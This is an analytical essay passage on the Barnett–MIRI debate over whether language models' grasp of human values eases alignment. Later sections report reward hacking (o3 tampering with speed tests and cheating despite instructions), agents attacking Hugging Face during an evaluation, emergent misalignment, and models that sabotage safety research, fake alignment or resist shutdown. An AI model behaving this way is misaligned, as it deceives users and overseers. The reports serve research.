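Barnett quoted a 2017 talk by Soares to support his reading of MIRI. In the talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about. He then divided the work into learning the right objective and connecting it properly to whatever chooses the actions. Barnett took this as evidence that MIRI had expected both to be difficult.

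He also cited an Arbital page, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. According to the page, we would ideally have a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its value as we truly intend it. Since a superintelligence could supply the description, this "probably solves the whole problem". Bensinger said in the discussion that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. But the function returns human value "in all its glory", whereas GPT-4 only agrees with ordinary people most of the time. The page is good evidence that MIRI thought value specification mattered, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 had done what MIRI was asking for.

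### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need bearings, he said, but better ones are no reason to be more hopeful about it.

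Barnett rightly complained that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. But the distinction between knowing human goals and adopting them limits what Barnett's argument can establish, because a robot may have access to an excellent judge of outcomes and still choose its actions by some other standard.

Bensinger argued that preferences are harder to get right than predictions because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A robot with a mistaken theory of human annoyance will make bad predictions, and the same faulty reasoning will probably hurt it elsewhere. But a robot can predict annoyance perfectly without caring about it, so nothing in the world corrects its indifference.

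A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalises, and that if they include enough examples of good conduct, training will penalise bad conduct as heavily as false beliefs. 1a3orn added that a system can learn finer distinctions as it improves. For example, a system that has learned never to lie will lose reward when it refuses to lie to Nazis, and will learn the exception. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, though its developers want it to make diamonds. If the AI believes that making diamonds for now will best serve its own goal, it will behave just as the developers hoped, and they will have nothing to penalise. 1a3orn thought this assumed a kind of coherent, long-range planning that developers need not reward.

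Another commenter asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Developers can change how a model behaves, which looks like some control over its motives. One commenter, Max H, replied that GPT-4 had little room for motives. When someone asks for a dangerous recipe, the first word of the answer, "Here" or "Sorry", mostly settles whether the model will help. GPT-4 produces that word in a single pass through its network, whereas a person might think about who is asking and what could go wrong. This objection is weaker now because leading models often write out long reasoning before they answer.

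Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two camps. He was willing to say that current models care about our preferences. He thought the problem was getting *powerful* AIs to care robustly, so that their concern survives new situations and a much more intensive search for ways to achieve their goals. He said he would be more hopeful if he saw a model that users could not trick into ignoring its safety training, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. This gives people who disagree about the word "care" something to test.

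### Phoning a stranger

One participant tried to restate the disagreement in terms of description length. If human values are complicated, a designer is unlikely to get them into a machine by luck. But now that GPT-4 exists, the designer can describe them very briefly by telling the machine to query GPT-4 about what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his view.

One of MIRI's defenders replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is as short as an instruction to ask GPT-4. Nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem, the defender argued, so Barnett would have to explain what GPT-4 adds.

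Several people tried to explain why the stranger fails. One said he is less intelligent than the superintelligence he is supposed to guide. Another said he would know nothing about the decision, couldn't absorb all the relevant facts, and would be far too slow to consult about every step. A language model built into the system has none of these problems, because it has the system's knowledge and runs at the same speed. The household robot may consider hundreds of movements while clearing a table. It can't phone the owner's sister about each one, but it could check each against a built-in model of what the owner would mind.

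The built-in adviser is much more useful than a stranger, but if it is weaker than the system that makes the plans, that system may find plans that the adviser approves by mistake. If the adviser is equally intelligent because it is part of the same system, developers need to know that it answers honestly. Barnett himself had said that a system might understand people and lie about it.

A further objection was that better knowledge makes every goal easier to describe, including the wrong ones. Suppose it takes 40 bits to pick out "what the owner wants" in a weak system and 35 to pick out "what the owner will praise". In a more knowledgeable system, the figures might fall to 15 and 10. The gap is still 5 bits, so if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, praise is 32 times as likely as the intended goal in both systems. The commenter who raised this thought that what mattered was the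 relative difficulty of the two goals, which progress in language models did not obviously improve. Barnett's argument is stronger when developers deliberately choose the concept than when they rely on training to favour it.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter who had read the whole discussion concluded that people were using "human values" in two ways. Barnett and most commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would value if they knew more and had reflected for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report the first kind of values, but a system would need to come up with new moral arguments and concepts to work out the second, which may be as hard as original science. The same commenter doubted that the second notion was coherent.

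Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings. His story of the burning building is about all the judgements "you would make", which seem to be already in your head. But in another text from 2008, he says that the future contains borderline cases that nobody has imagined and that people would have to settle by moral argument. If so, no set of human-labelled examples could convey everything that "good" means.

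Soares made a similar point with an everyday dilemma. Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, so you should call an ambulance. He had never expected it to be hard to get an AI to know this. He said the hard part of value specification is finding a concept that is still worth pursuing when something very powerful pursues it. He did not think ordinary people could do this directly either, but a careful person might do it indirectly, by designing a machine to find out what people would want on reflection. He suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If it came up with such an indirect scheme by itself, that would be some evidence of deep and original thinking.

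Barnett's best response was that MIRI had not asked for perfection at the first attempt. Yudkowsky had recommended building AIs for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients, before anyone tried to build one that could safely run the future. Arbital described even this as "insanely difficult", partly because the AI would need to know which side effects people would mind. Ordinary human judgement is a large part of what a designer needs for such tasks, and GPT-4 was a real advance in supplying it. The AI would not need to know what humanity would conclude after ten thousand years of reflection.

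### Understanding before superintelligence

Everyone in the exchange agreed that a superintelligence would understand people. They disagreed about whether MIRI had expected useful understanding to come earlier. A commenter called gallabytes said Yudkowsky had clearly expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after, or very slightly before, becoming superintelligent. Somebody brought up a remark Yudkowsky had once praised, that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Others answered that the remark was a prediction about how quickly AIs would gain great power after learning language, not a claim that alignment was hard because AIs lacked language.

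Bensinger, of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match humans at science in general. In a passage that Barnett quoted, Soares, also of MIRI, granted that the argument that humanity would be "completely foreign" to an AI grown from a simple program with little exposure to people does not apply to language models. He added that he did not particularly remember anyone having made the argument.

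The timing matters even if nobody at MIRI relied on that argument. Unlike the programmer in Bensinger's genie essay, a developer who starts with a language model can use what the model knows while she can still change the model.

Yudkowsky counted language models as a small reason for optimism, because readable English sentences might end up at the centre of an AI's thinking. He considered deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because people can't tell how a neural network reaches its conclusions. He also wanted AIs to have aims such as changing the world as little as possible and accepting correction, but said these aims are not in the training data because humans do not have them. One reply was that people write about these aims, so a model can learn what they are. That is a good answer about knowledge, but it leaves open whether developers can make a model keep such aims when they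 conflict with its other goals.

One of Barnett's critics conceded that GPT-4's common sense had to be some evidence in his favor, given how people would have reacted if it had lacked any. Barnett said he did not think the problem of getting an AI to care about human goals was solved, and that he had not been arguing that alignment was easy.

### A machine that won't care

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate their view that an AI good enough at predicting the world will know exactly what its operators meant. They therefore reject a hypothetical argument that AIs will blindly carry on with a task until it wipes out humanity, without ever knowing that people would have objected, although they think its conclusion is probably true. Their worry is that a superintelligence "won't care what we want, not that it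 won't know".

They call the mistake in that argument mechanomorphism, the assumption that a machine must behave as people imagine machines do. Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 he described a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as "wonderful and extremely human", and in 1997 he lost a match to it. Deep Blue found such moves by searching a vast number of positions and scoring them fairly crudely, without taking any pleasure in chess.

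The chess example supports the critics who say that a machine doesn't need human faculties to understand people. But Yudkowsky and Soares also use it to argue that a machine can predict people without the mental machinery that makes them kind or fair, just as it can play chess without the machinery that people use.

They apply this to language models on two other pages of the book's website. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* distinguishes the machinery needed to be one person from that needed to predict many different people. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they accept that models have learned a lot about words like "kindness", but deny that this makes the models pursue what people mean by them. They point to chatbots that seemed to try to keep psychotic users psychotic.

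Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book's argument, thinks that pessimists often use such incidents one-sidedly. If bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour there should be evidence that it is easier. He also observes that models that deceived people or resisted being shut down mostly did so for reasons a human can recognise, such as finishing a task or protecting a value that developers had taught them. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. But he expects that the motives of current systems would seem quite alien if we understood them properly, and he warns that the record could change fast.

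Barnett was also one of the three critics who reviewed the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. On value specification, the two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has to list and weight every human desire. Designers could in principle build an AI that understands what it means to "do what we mean" and is motivated to do it. They think this is far beyond current training methods, especially for companies in a race. Their remaining disagreement with Barnett is mostly about whether developers can make a system pursue a goal it already understands.

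### How close is close enough

More than a year before Barnett's essay, Grace (2022) questioned in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* whether an AI needs to adopt human goals exactly. People differ in what they value, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than another human in its place. Grace adds a larger region of values that are tolerable because incentives restrain those who hold them, as they do many unpleasant people, but she expects this region to be smaller for very capable AIs.

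She then asks how much a trained AI's values would differ from human values. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as someone listing human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom. But networks trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A system that learned its values from a great deal of data would probably make many small errors instead, and Grace could not think of a small error that would clearly be catastrophic.

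Her analogy works for systems that imitate. A network that generates faces produces typical ones, which are what it has learned best. A system that searches for the highest-scoring example may find something far from typical. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that image classifiers would label with great confidence. The classifiers were accurate on ordinary photographs, but many of the pictures the search found looked to people like static or abstract patterns. Similarly, small errors in an AI's learned values may not matter much when it chooses among ordinary actions, but if it looks for the best possible future according to those values, it may find one that scores well only because of the errors.

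Grace replies partly that an AI may not search so hard for ways to achieve its objective. She imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of simple reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It never looks for strange new ways to tidy, so a slight mistake about what "tidy" means stays slight. She thinks customers may prefer such systems, because an AI that pursued its objective relentlessly would cause trouble whenever its user had described the objective badly. The robot that leaves a jigsaw alone out of trained habit would not have adopted its owner's goals very deeply, but the owner might be perfectly satisfied with it.

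Yudkowsky and Soares deny that partial success at aligning an AI brings partial benefits. They say in their supplement that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. An AI that cared a little about "free people getting what they want", among millions of other preferences, might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't harm one another, or hold them forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the people it preserved, just as humans who love nature might still want to get rid of parasites.

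These examples show that a short phrase leaves much unspecified. They are less effective against Grace's argument, which is about an AI that learns from many examples of what people want. Such an AI would have seen that people object to most of these outcomes. She is more worried about an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and the argument from small errors would no longer apply.

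Carlsmith avoids some of this dispute by requiring less of AIs. He accepts that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future, so he wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever their view of the ideal future. An image classifier can sort photographs of cats reliably without matching human judgment on every possible picture, and he thinks an AI with somewhat strange motives could likewise be reliable in the situations it actually encounters. He still thinks that relying on strange motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

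### Cheating with the user's wishes in view

Experiments on language models now give some direct evidence about how knowledge and motives are related. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that several recent models had been reward hacking on its programming tasks. This means they got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing what the user wanted. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code. It looked up the answer the scoring program had already worked out and interfered with how the test measured the code's speed.

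After o3 had cheated, METR's researchers asked it whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. On one task where o3 cheated in every run, they also told it to use the intended methods or not to cheat, and it still cheated in most runs.

The answers to the question are not conclusive, because a question about conduct can sound like an accusation, and o3 may not have considered the user's wishes while it was working. The runs with explicit instructions are stronger evidence, because o3 had just read the user's wish and could understand it. They are the closest real case so far to the robot that can predict its owner's objection word for word and still tips the jigsaw into its box.

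Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a model that can sometimes pass by cheating may simply learn to cheat. The cheating therefore does not show that o3 had a hidden, alien goal. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how they would be scored.

### A bad example spreads

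Other experiments suggest that what a model knows about people can affect its motives. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics or the future of humanity.

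Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were clearly bad, such as claims that AIs should enslave humans or dangerous advice about medicines for a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

In the experiment's most informative comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. This copy did not become generally malicious. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what providing it implied about the assistant, which was helping a student in one case and betraying a user's trust in the other. The first copy had apparently learned from human writing what sort of character would betray someone this way, and it began to behave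 more like that character in general.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour in the same way. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real exercises where those methods worked. When it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

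These results complicate the claim that a model's knowledge of human values has no influence on its motives. A system that knew nothing about betrayal could not have generalised from insecure code to contempt for humanity. But such knowledge can make a model's motives better or worse, because a model that has learned what a considerate person is like has also learned what a malicious one is like. The experiments are also limited evidence, since most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and saying that AIs should rule is different from trying to make it happen.

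### Which character the model plays

In February 2026 Anthropic published the persona selection model, a general explanation of such results. To predict human writing, a network has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, including robots from science fiction. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. An assistant that secretly writes insecure code would probably do other harmful things, but writing insecure code when the user asked for it reveals nothing bad. Anthropic's researchers compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

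The explanation would apply to the household robot too. Suppose its developers reward it for sweeping half-finished jigsaws into their boxes. It might conclude that it is the sort of servant who doesn't care about other people's projects, and become careless with their letters and knitting as well. If the developers first told it that the owners had given up on the jigsaws, the same training might not make it careless.

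On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that predicting many people differs from being one of them, but the difference may matter less than they suppose. Although a network can imitate thousands of characters, its behaviour could come almost entirely from the one that training has selected. A network that understands human goals would be able to imitate a considerate character, but developers would still have to select that character through training, because the same network can also imitate people who know what others want and don't care.

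Anthropic's researchers leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. The network might run the character and have no aims of its own, or it might have other aims and play the character only when that serves them. They also don't know how well the explanation will hold as developers use more reinforcement learning, which could give a model habits that belong to no character in human writing. The cheating that METR observed could belong to a recognisable character, such as an employee who games his targets, or it could be a habit that reinforcement learning produced without drawing on any idea of a person. Developers could test this by rewarding a model for an exploit that no human would recognise as cheating and checking whether its character still changed.
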